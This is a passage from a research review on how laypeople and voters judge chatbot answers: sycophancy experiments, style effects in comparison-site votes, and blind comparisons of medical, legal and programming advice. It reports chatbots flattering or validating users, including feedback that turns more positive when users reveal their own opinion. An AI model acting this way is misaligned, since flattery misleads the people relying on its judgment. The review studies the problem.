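The experiment also measured decisions, with more reassuring results than those of Cheng and colleagues. The default chatbot brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot did so less, but it did not leave them further apart than participants who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that chatting would push the two sides further apart, as it should if a chatbot simply reinforced people's views.

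The proposed explanation is that people expect a chatbot to favor their views, so they discount its support but still learn something from the facts and objections it mentions. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. The default chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

The two studies' findings on harm differ, perhaps because Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbots with no chatbot. People may also find it easier to discount support for an investment than support in a quarrel with a friend.

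### Advice that contradicts intuition or opinion

People can also dislike being contradicted even when the advice does not judge them. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Asheley Landrum, Nitin Verma and Amanda Kehrberg with 1,502 American adults. Participants read invented conversations in which someone asked a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT for health advice. The wording of the advice did not depend on the adviser.

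One conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort. The researchers varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect, but the unexpected advice was still medically accurate. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of expected advice 3.46 on average and unexpected advice 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort, where rejecting sound advice could do the most harm.

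This gap was about as large as the effect of the adviser's identity. Participants rated the human nurse at 3.53, ChatGPT at 3.21 and the AI nurse at 3.13. In another conversation, about egg freezing, they found advice with a conservative slant less credible.

Laypeople's expectations are least reliable where they most need an adviser, and the experiment shows that accurate advice starts at a disadvantage when it contradicts those expectations. People whose expectations about health are usually right do have some reason to doubt advice that contradicts them. Landrum points out that her team studied how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. The participants also read about someone else's problem and never talked to a chatbot.

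Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and worked through their ideas in more depth.

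The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought. This again suggests that ordinary chatbots already provide most of the validation that users enjoy. People liked the chatbot that challenged them less but thought it had taught them more, so a single question about satisfaction can miss what people gain from being challenged.

### Agreement, praise and friendly tone

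Most of these experiments changed some combination of agreement, praise and friendliness at the same time. Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that she plans to stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the heating. The chatbot agrees with her if it says that withholding rent is a good plan, praises her if it says that she has thought the matter through unusually well, and is friendly if it says that a week without heating sounds miserable. It can be friendly and still warn her that she might be evicted, or coldly tell her to go ahead.

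In their experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues separated tone from approval by writing each reply in both a warm, informal style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the journal version's analysis, it also had no significant effect of its own on quality ratings, trust or willingness to return. The one exception was that approval raised trust in the AI's moral character less when the reply was warm. The conversational style in the experiment that McVerry describes did make false health claims more credible, so tone may matter more when people judge facts than when they judge a quarrel.

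Friendliness and agreement are also harder to separate in real systems than in written replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. A user who chooses the friendlier of two chatbots may therefore unintentionally choose the one that agrees with them more.

Praise seems to be the least dependable way to win trust. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery raised trust in the AI system but left the attitudes largely unchanged. In Yu and Rau's experiment, trust fell at the levels that combined support with strong praise. The replies at those levels were also more one-sided, so the praise may not have been the only cause.

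A chatbot's praise for someone's work also carries little information about the work. When Naveed and Fain told the default chatbot that the user really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 2.2% when they said that the user really disliked the same work. Even the objective version's feedback became more positive in 65.2% of comparisons after the user expressed a liking, so a user who wants an honest opinion would do better not to reveal their own.

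### Whether users want flattery or dislike contradiction

The results fit a dislike of being contradicted better than a simple desire for flattery. If users mainly dislike contradiction, their ratings should rise as a chatbot stops contradicting them and then level off, rather than keep rising as it becomes more flattering. In Naveed and Fain's study, nearly all of the difference was between the objective version and the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked a chatbot less when it became more sycophantic than the default. In Yu and Rau's experiment, even a neutral reply, which offered no support, earned more trust than a critical one.

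However, users seem to enjoy some validation. Moderately supportive replies seemed warmer than neutral ones, and people discussing relationships may welcome much more support. The default chatbots in these studies already agreed with users a good deal, so the experiments that used them as a baseline mostly show that people do not want even more agreement. There is also a practical limit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it was too sycophantic.

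It is also unclear whether people object to being contradicted or to how a chatbot does it. Naveed and Fain told the objective version to be respectful, but participants found it less respectful than the other versions. Participants may have taken disagreement as a lack of respect, or the instructions may have made the chatbot blunt. An experiment could settle this by having a chatbot make the same correction in several tones and comparing each with an answer that makes no correction.

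A layperson choosing between two chatbots is therefore at greatest risk of being misled when they hold a mistaken belief and only one of the chatbots corrects it. Their dislike of being contradicted may lead them to prefer the chatbot that leaves the mistake alone, even if it doesn't flatter them.

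## What millions of side-by-side votes reveal about style and accuracy

Most participants in the chatbot experiments saw one system at a time and judged answers to questions that researchers had chosen. People who cast preference votes compare two answers to a question of their own, which is closer to choosing between two chatbots. There are also far more of these voters, and by 2024 Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had collected over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 systems through their website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena).

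However, voters don't give reasons for their choices, and two answers from different systems differ in many ways at once. Researchers therefore have to use statistics to separate the effect of length from everything else.

### How style adjustment works

Researchers usually write the Bradley–Terry model in terms of the logarithms of the systems' strengths. If these are a for system A and b for system B, then:

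P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

For strengths of 3 and 1, a − b is about 1.10, and A should win 75% of the votes.

Style adjustment adds differences between the two answers to the difference between the two systems:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each w is that feature's weight. Researchers estimate the strengths and weights together by choosing the values that best fit all the votes. They can separate the strengths from the weights because every system's answers vary in length.

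Suppose A is slightly weaker than B, with a − b = −0.30. If their answers are equally long, A wins 43% of the votes. If A's answer is one standard deviation longer and the weight on length is 0.39, the total rises to 0.09 and A wins 52%. So if A usually writes longer answers than B, an unadjusted ranking will put A first, while one adjusted for length will put B first.

Some studies report a feature's weight as a change in the odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Two evenly matched systems each have odds of 1 to 1. If a feature raises one system's odds by 19%, they become 1.19 to 1, a 54% chance of winning.

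In *Does style matter?* (2024), an early use of the method, LMSYS adjusted its Chatbot Arena ranking for length, headings, bold type and lists. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three had a weight above 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists tended to be longer and some of the effect of length was attributed to the lists. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Later researchers have kept the method, though developers have since replaced those systems.

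In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and emoji to the adjustment. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the researchers accounted for length, formatting and the systems' strengths, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Very positive answers had apparently won mostly for other reasons, such as being longer or coming from systems that voters liked anyway. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

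### Bold type, length and vocabulary in French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined more features, using votes from compar:IA, the French government's comparison website. They analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 systems, excluding ties. About one in nine conversations continued after the vote, so they measured only the text on screen when the person voted.

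The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Blocks of computer code | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
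| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column covers the 127,092 votes for which the researchers had every measurement. The figures for lists (+1.7%) and code blocks (+0.8%) were not statistically significant.

Bold type had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature, but the figure fell each time the researchers accounted for more features. Answers with a lot of bold type also tend to be long and full of lists, so researchers cannot tell from the votes exactly how much each feature contributes. The remaining +11.0% would give an answer a 53% chance of beating an evenly matched rival.

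In the full analysis, vocabulary variety was more strongly linked to winning than bold type was. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the average share of different words in every 50-word stretch, so an answer did not score higher simply for being longer. They warn that a high score may reflect specialised terms as much as good writing. Names explain only part of the effect, which was still +13.3% when they ignored capitalised words. A voter who favours precise, specific language may be responding to a real sign of knowledge, but may also be swayed by impressive terms, just as people found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

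By contrast, an answer's score on a standard French readability formula made almost no difference, with a weight close to zero. Such formulas measure fluency only crudely, and the study had no more direct measure. Still, the result fits Wänke and Hansen's argument that people react to fluency when it differs from what they expect. Almost all chatbots now write smoothly, so fluency may no longer help voters tell them apart.

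Bold type mattered much less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single question, as they did in about 89% of cases, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8%, with length and language taken into account. When they had asked at least one more question, it raised the odds by 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on layout when they know little else about a system, and rely on it less once they have seen how the system handles a follow-up. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully.

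The researchers also estimated the effect of bold type by subject. It was largest for politics (+63.7%), law (+43.9%) and health (+36.0%), and smallest for education (+15.0%). These figures are not adjusted for length, and those for smaller subjects are uncertain, so the exact order means little. Even so, there is no sign that voters respond less to layout when they ask about medicine or law, where many are presumably laypeople.

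Adjusting for formatting reversed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of the pairings that voters saw, but such adjustments matter more for systems with an unusual style. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 systems moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### How much accuracy counts

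None of these analyses measured whether the answers were correct. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) assessed accuracy for 128,317 English-language Arena votes on 105 systems, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10 and told it to ignore style, length and helpfulness. An answer could score 10 only if every checkable claim was correct.

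The researchers then estimated how accuracy and 13 features of style affected people's choices. They assumed that a lower accuracy score never made an answer more attractive to the average user, but not that each point of accuracy was worth the same. They also let tastes vary between users. The table gives the chance that a user with average tastes picks the first of two otherwise similar answers, provided the user does not reject both. The researchers reported the first three figures and the one for tables of data, and the others follow from their published weights.

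| Difference between the answers | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|
| The first scores 7 for accuracy and the second scores 3 | 73% |
| The first scores 10 and the second scores 7 | 57% |
| The first is one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| The first scores 10 and the second scores 9 | 53% |
| Only the first contains a table of data | 54% |
| The first is one standard deviation easier to read | 53% |
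| Only the first has a positive tone | 51% |
| Only the first uses assertive wording | 49% |
| Only the first uses tentative wording | 48% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices, which is the best evidence from votes that style does not decide everything. But this was mostly because people usually avoided answers with serious errors. They were not much more likely to choose a perfect answer than one with a minor error or an unsupported claim.

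Length can therefore outweigh a small difference in accuracy. If an answer that scores 7 is one standard deviation longer than a perfect one, the weights imply that the average user picks the less accurate answer about 52% of the time. If the longer answer scores only 3, the user picks it about 29% of the time. One standard deviation is a big difference, however. Most answers had between 81 and 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words), which suggests that an answer one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long.

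Voters might respond strongly to bad errors and weakly to small ones for at least two reasons: they may mind small errors less, or they may not notice them. The second would matter more for laypeople, because a small error, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise correct answer, can be serious. It isn't possible to tell from the votes which explanation is right.

People can spot some errors without knowing the subject. One user asked when China's college entrance exam takes place. The chatbot replied that it is usually on the last Saturday and Sunday of June, then gave 7 and 8 June as the dates for both 2023 and 2024. GLM 5.2 scored the answer 5 because the dates contradict the rule. A reader who knows nothing about Chinese exams could have spotted this too, so the contradiction is exoteric in Goldman's terms, although the correct date may be esoteric. Voters may therefore succeed partly by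 noticing errors of this kind, but nobody has sorted the errors in these votes by whether a layperson could see them.

Before any adjustment, the link between accuracy and winning looks weaker. When two answers had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time. That rose to 64% when the scores fell into different bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10). Both figures count a tie as half a win for each answer.

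### Problems with an AI judge of accuracy

GLM 5.2 can be wrong too, so Fradkin and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the same answers. The two models put an answer in the same band an estimated 81% of the time, but of the answers GLM 5.2 had put in the middle band, Claude Opus 4.8 put only 46% there. When both models rated one answer in a vote as more accurate than the other, they picked the same one 84% of the time.

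Random mistakes by the judge would make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is. When the judge wrongly gives the more accurate answer a lower score, the analysis counts votes for that answer as votes against accuracy. But if the judge and voters share a bias, such as a tendency to believe persuasive answers, voters will seem better at recognising accuracy than they are. Disagreements between the two judges were not significantly related to length, tables or emoji, which is somewhat reassuring, though both could have the same bias.

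The systems in the study are also old, and Fradkin and colleagues note that the latest ones are much better. About 69% of answers in the whole sample scored 7 or higher, compared with 82% for ten of the better-known systems, which the researchers tested separately. As systems improve, more votes will be between two fairly accurate answers, where accuracy has had the least influence. Style could then decide a larger share of votes even if people's tastes stay the same.

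### Assertive and tentative wording

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people thought an answer was more likely to be right when it was worded confidently. In the Arena votes, confidence had little effect on average. Voters were slightly less likely to choose tentatively worded answers, but assertive wording did not help.

The two results are compatible, because people can find an answer more believable without preferring it. Steyvers and colleagues also varied confidence strongly and deliberately, whereas Fradkin and colleagues used a small language model to label each answer as assertive or not and tentative or not. These labels are so broad that an answer that is tentative about one minor point could receive the same label as one that is tentative about its conclusion.

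The small averages also hide large differences between users. The estimates imply that about 45% of users like assertive wording and 55% dislike it, while about 37% like tentative wording. Some of these users may be like the listeners who trust a moderately confident adviser more than a highly confident one. A table makes an answer more attractive to the average user, but 42% of users would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji. Length is the exception, since only 9% of users prefer shorter answers.

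### Users who seem to ignore accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. This estimate depends on an assumption about how the weights vary between users, so it is not a count of people who don't care whether an answer is true.

The researchers assumed that the weights follow a bell curve, except that nobody can prefer an answer for being less accurate. Any part of the curve below zero therefore counts as exactly zero, and that part contains 16% of users. When the researchers dropped this restriction, the votes fitted the curve equally well, and 10% of users came out as mildly preferring less accurate answers. When they instead sorted users into three groups, the fit improved:

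| Share of users | Weight on accuracy, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 35% | Close to zero |
| 48% | About one-fifth |
| 17% | 5.3 times |

Depending on the assumption, 16% or 35% of users seem indifferent to accuracy. In the three-group version, a minority of voters accounts for nearly all of the average effect of accuracy. This would make sense if a few voters knew enough to recognise the better answer and most did not, but we can't tell from the votes what anyone knew.

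A voter can also care about accuracy and still have a weight of zero on it. Someone who badly wants the right answer to a legal question but cannot tell which answer is right will choose on other grounds, and their votes will look the same as those of someone who doesn't care. The judge's mistakes also make voters seem more indifferent to accuracy than they are, because voters cannot respond to a difference that exists only in the scores.

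The figures may not describe fixed types of people, because Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as independent and did not follow individuals from one vote to the next. The same person might care about accuracy when asking about a medicine and ignore it when asking for a birthday poem. They estimated that accuracy counted for less on questions where voters tend to reward long, heavily formatted answers. On a question one standard deviation further in that direction than average, a perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 54% of the time, compared with 57% on an average question.

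### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should help laypeople, who can check whether a source supports a claim even if they could not have answered the question themselves. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affect votes on chatbots that search the web. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 systems over seven weeks in spring 2025. Answers with more citations were more likely to win (weight 0.209), as were longer answers (weight 0.334).

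To check the citations, the researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 of the cited web pages. A language model split each answer into claims and labelled the page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels.

Irrelevant citations had almost as much weight as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant pages were not obviously irrelevant. Some were loosely related to the subject, and the content of others differed slightly from the claim. Judging by the votes, few people checked more than whether a source was there.

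These are correlations, and the link between citations and votes may be indirect. Systems that retrieve more of the web tend to cite more pages and write longer answers, so an answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more information. But that would not explain why supporting citations had almost no advantage over irrelevant ones. If voters had been opening the links and marking answers down for bad ones, that advantage should have been larger.

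Voters favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues inspected some of the rejected answers and found sensible reasons for the votes against Wikipedia. Its articles are often long and broad, and they may be out of date for a question about current events. One rejected answer cited Wikipedia for sports news, while the other answer cited the sports pages of a news outlet.

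The influence of citations also varied with the kind of request. They made no significant difference when people wanted practical instructions, perhaps because people can check instructions by trying them. They mattered most when people wanted an analysis, which is harder to check.

### Padding or completeness

Length is the style feature most consistently linked to winning, and the hardest to interpret. A longer answer may repeat itself, or it may mention an exception that the shorter one left out. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If so, adjusting scores for length removes some of the credit for quality along with the credit for padding.

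Several findings suggest that voters don't simply prefer longer answers. In the French votes, extra length raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were short, but by only 6.3% when they were already long. This is consistent with the first few hundred words adding something useful and later ones adding less. In Search Arena, length carried less than half as much weight when people wanted a single fact as it did overall.

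People also say they value completeness. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who uploaded their own data and compared two full reports analysing it. The reason voters gave most often was "more complete". Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, even after the researchers accounted for which system had written them. The systems were recent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the preference for full, well-illustrated answers has not disappeared as systems have improved. But a long report can seem complete without being so, and the reasons people give are not always the ones that influenced them. Three AI judges, shown 500 of the same pairs, gave less weight to figures and more to whether the numbers were consistent.

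If voters' taste for style were purely a bias, removing its influence should make the rankings agree better with outside tests of what the systems can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such tests, in science, mathematics, programming and general ability. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven than the unadjusted one did, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

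This is weak evidence against the idea that style merely distorts the votes. The comparisons covered between 10 and 38 systems each, and some of the systems that moved furthest were missing from the broadest one. The tests also measure how well a system solves hard problems, not how accurately it answers everyday questions. Better systems tend to format more. Among the 116 systems, the correlation between heavy formatting and a high unadjusted rating was 0.60. Formatting may therefore be a somewhat valid cue for choosing between systems, even if adding it to an answer doesn't make that answer more accurate.

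Knowing which system is more accurate on average would be a weak guide to whether a single answer is right. In data from Fradkin and colleagues, differences between systems' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% was variation among answers from the same system.

The experiments are more informative about single answers, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increased people's trust without helping them spot errors. So voters may be right that longer answers are often fuller, but wrong to treat length as a sign that an answer is correct. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that comparison websites randomly vary the formatting of identical answers, which would show how many votes are due to formatting alone.

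### Who votes

LMArena's voters are volunteers, and the site tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure which answer is better. The votes therefore come disproportionately from people who felt able to judge, whether or not they were. Someone who needs to act on medical advice cannot always avoid choosing between answers.

Termignon and colleagues believe the French voters on compar:IA are more interested in AI and digital tools than the general public, partly because schools and universities use the site. Visitors also know that the site may publish what they type, which discourages confidential questions about work, health or legal trouble. Some visitors test the systems with questions they can already answer. They are not laypeople on those questions, so their votes probably make the public look better at recognising accuracy than it is.

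Termignon and colleagues suspect that some other voters go by length, tone or layout without reading both answers carefully. Tamara Broderick and her colleagues, who studied how a few votes can change which system ranks first, found influential votes that had apparently gone to the worse answer. Broderick told MIT News that perhaps the voters clicked on the wrong one, weren't paying attention or "honestly didn't know which one was better".

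Still, voters are not choosing at random. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge a sample of 100 comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement is legitimate, because only the person who asked the question knows exactly what they wanted.

None of these collections records whether a voter knew the subject. A programmer who runs the code in both answers and a patient comparing two explanations of a blood test each cast one vote, and the published averages combine them. Crowd-workers in the study by Sharma and colleagues chose the truthful answer less often when a misconception was harder to recognise as false. If voters do the same, laypeople respond to accuracy less than these averages suggest, especially on the questions where they most need help.

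## Blind comparisons in medicine, law and programming

To test directly whether laypeople prefer the worse answer, researchers would have them choose between two real answers without knowing who wrote them, and have specialists grade both for accuracy. Few studies do all of this. In some, laypeople rate answers one at a time. In others, nobody grades the answers for accuracy, or the people judging them know the subject.

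### Medical answers that physicians had graded

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from the telemedicine site HealthTap. They had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged each AI answer and found 56% highly accurate. The researchers classed the other 44%, which most of the physicians had doubts about, as inaccurate.

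In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came at random from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by AI and 30 inaccurate ones by AI. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale, except in the first row:

| What participants reported | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
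| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| They would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| They understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' on all three measures. They called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones. They never chose between two answers to the same question, so the experiment cannot show how many would have picked an inaccurate one.

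All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length does not explain the appeal of the AI answers. The three kinds also did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. Participants still found the AI answers easier to understand, perhaps because some of the doctors had typed in a hurry. One doctor's advice on taping fingers contains broken sentences and misspellings such as "circulaiton", which a readability formula does not detect.

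The physicians' standard is also weak because the four who graded the AI answers knew that AI had written them. When three of them graded the doctors' answers too, they rated the AI answers significantly less accurate. Six other physicians graded both sets without knowing who wrote them, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers in the inaccurate group might therefore have passed a blind review, and nobody had removed inaccurate answers from the doctors' group. The laypeople may have been roughly right to rate AI and doctors about equally overall, but they barely distinguished the AI's good answers from its doubtful ones, which was a more serious failure.

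### Legal advice that nobody graded

Laypeople also favoured AI advice on law in Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), *Objection Overruled!* Three British lawyers and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Fifty people who did not know who had written each answer rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a nine-point scale. ChatGPT's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Each participant saw only one answer to each question, so these are again ratings rather than choices between answers.

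The researchers did not assess the accuracy of the advice, so the results do not show that laypeople preferred worse advice. However, the published examples show that the choice of adviser could matter. In one, a council had rejected a homeowner's plan for a coloured metal fence, and ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material matter only in special cases, such as a listed building or a conservation area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

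The lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words to ChatGPT's 124, so participants did not simply prefer longer answers. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read by a standard readability formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge while chatbots often sound overconfident. They did not vary complexity and confidence separately, so either explanation could be right.

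The preference for AI advice depended partly on not knowing its source. Another 50 participants, who knew who had written each answer, rated ChatGPT's answers (7.42) and the lawyers' (7.30) about equally. When Shekar and colleagues attached random labels to answers, people trusted the accurate AI answers more if the label named a doctor. Knowing the source may therefore protect people who are comparing a chatbot with a professional, but it helps less when they are comparing two chatbots.

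### Wrong programming answers

An older study of programmers comes closer to measuring how often people choose a wrong answer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52%. They used the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, so the error rate does not describe today's chatbots.

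Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and made 56 comparisons in all. The researchers hid who wrote each answer and formatted both the same way, but participants still identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, from cues such as its formal style and length. By contrast, laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study correctly guessed who wrote a medical answer only about half the time.

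The programmers preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, so they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in roughly a quarter of all comparisons. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong if they had chosen without regard to accuracy and covered all the questions equally. The numbers are too small to show that the programmers did worse than this, but there is no sign that they favoured ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

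The programmers could search the web and run the code, yet they failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made wrong answers seem right. Some also liked ChatGPT's polite, textbook style, and one said it seemed to be "trying to teach me something". Ten of the twelve said correctness was the main reason for their preferences, but the programmers evidently sometimes judged it by how well ChatGPT explained its answers.

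### Newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026), a small study, suggests that laypeople still have trouble telling which system specialists would choose. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

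The physicians saw clear differences between the three systems, rating ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople gave all three similarly high ratings for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. They did not prefer a worse system, but their ratings would not have led them to the one the physicians thought best.

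The physicians very rarely reported finding invented facts, so the systems probably differed more in completeness and smaller inaccuracies than in obvious falsehoods. Arena voters also responded least to differences between two fairly accurate answers. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, because the researchers limited its answers to 300 tokens.

Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so ease of understanding was a misleading cue to their quality. For Gemini, however, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. These patterns may not hold elsewhere, because the study used only 30 answers from each system and ten lay raters, whose average age was about 25. The laypeople also never rated accuracy, so some may have trusted an answer without being sure it was correct.

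### Judging accuracy by form

People may misjudge accuracy partly because they do not separate it from other qualities. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens. Three evaluators scored several chatbots' answers to 23 questions in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. Two analysts scored the answers themselves and then examined the evaluators' scores and comments. All five were academics in communication technology. They knew a good deal about AI but were laypeople on many of the questions, which covered subjects such as refunds for bus passengers and changes to Portugal's health service.

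In the first round, the evaluators scored qualities such as correctness, depth, consistency and bias separately. Their comments showed that they often confused these qualities, for example by judging correctness by how much detail an answer gave. One evaluator complained that a response was "too brief" when the analysts considered it clear and complete. In the second round, the evaluators tended to find answers with more references more credible, even when the references were irrelevant or had broken links.

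The evaluators also overlooked mistakes that required no special knowledge to notice. One user wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. A chatbot recommended three blossom festivals held at other times, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported such misplaced information. In the third round, the researchers asked about a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly said so, but then listed changes that the analysts considered speculation, and none of the evaluators objected.

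Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. However, the researchers changed both the questions and the scoring forms between rounds, so they cannot separate the effect of dense or tiring work from that of these changes. They also give no overall count of missed errors. The study usefully describes how three careful readers went wrong, but it cannot show how common such mistakes are or how quickly judgment deteriorates.

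### Specialists in their own field

Specialists respond to some of the same cues even in their own field. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who compared pairs of answers to their own medical questions. The clinicians preferred answers with more bold type and lists. Unlike in the public votes, length had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other features.

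Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have cited accuracy less often because they found both answers accurate and chose the more detailed one. Nobody graded the answers independently, so it is unclear from the votes whether layout led clinicians to choose worse answers.

The comments do show that expertise helps catch some errors. One clinician saw that a chatbot had misidentified a sign of Alzheimer's disease in brain tissue, a mistake few laypeople could have spotted. Another noticed that a chatbot had cited a reference that did not seem to exist, but a layperson could also have discovered this by looking it up.

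In an experiment with known right answers, citations helped specialists overall but also misled them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

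Apparent support from a source was a valid cue. The system was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source, and on 66% of the rest. When the physicians were wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

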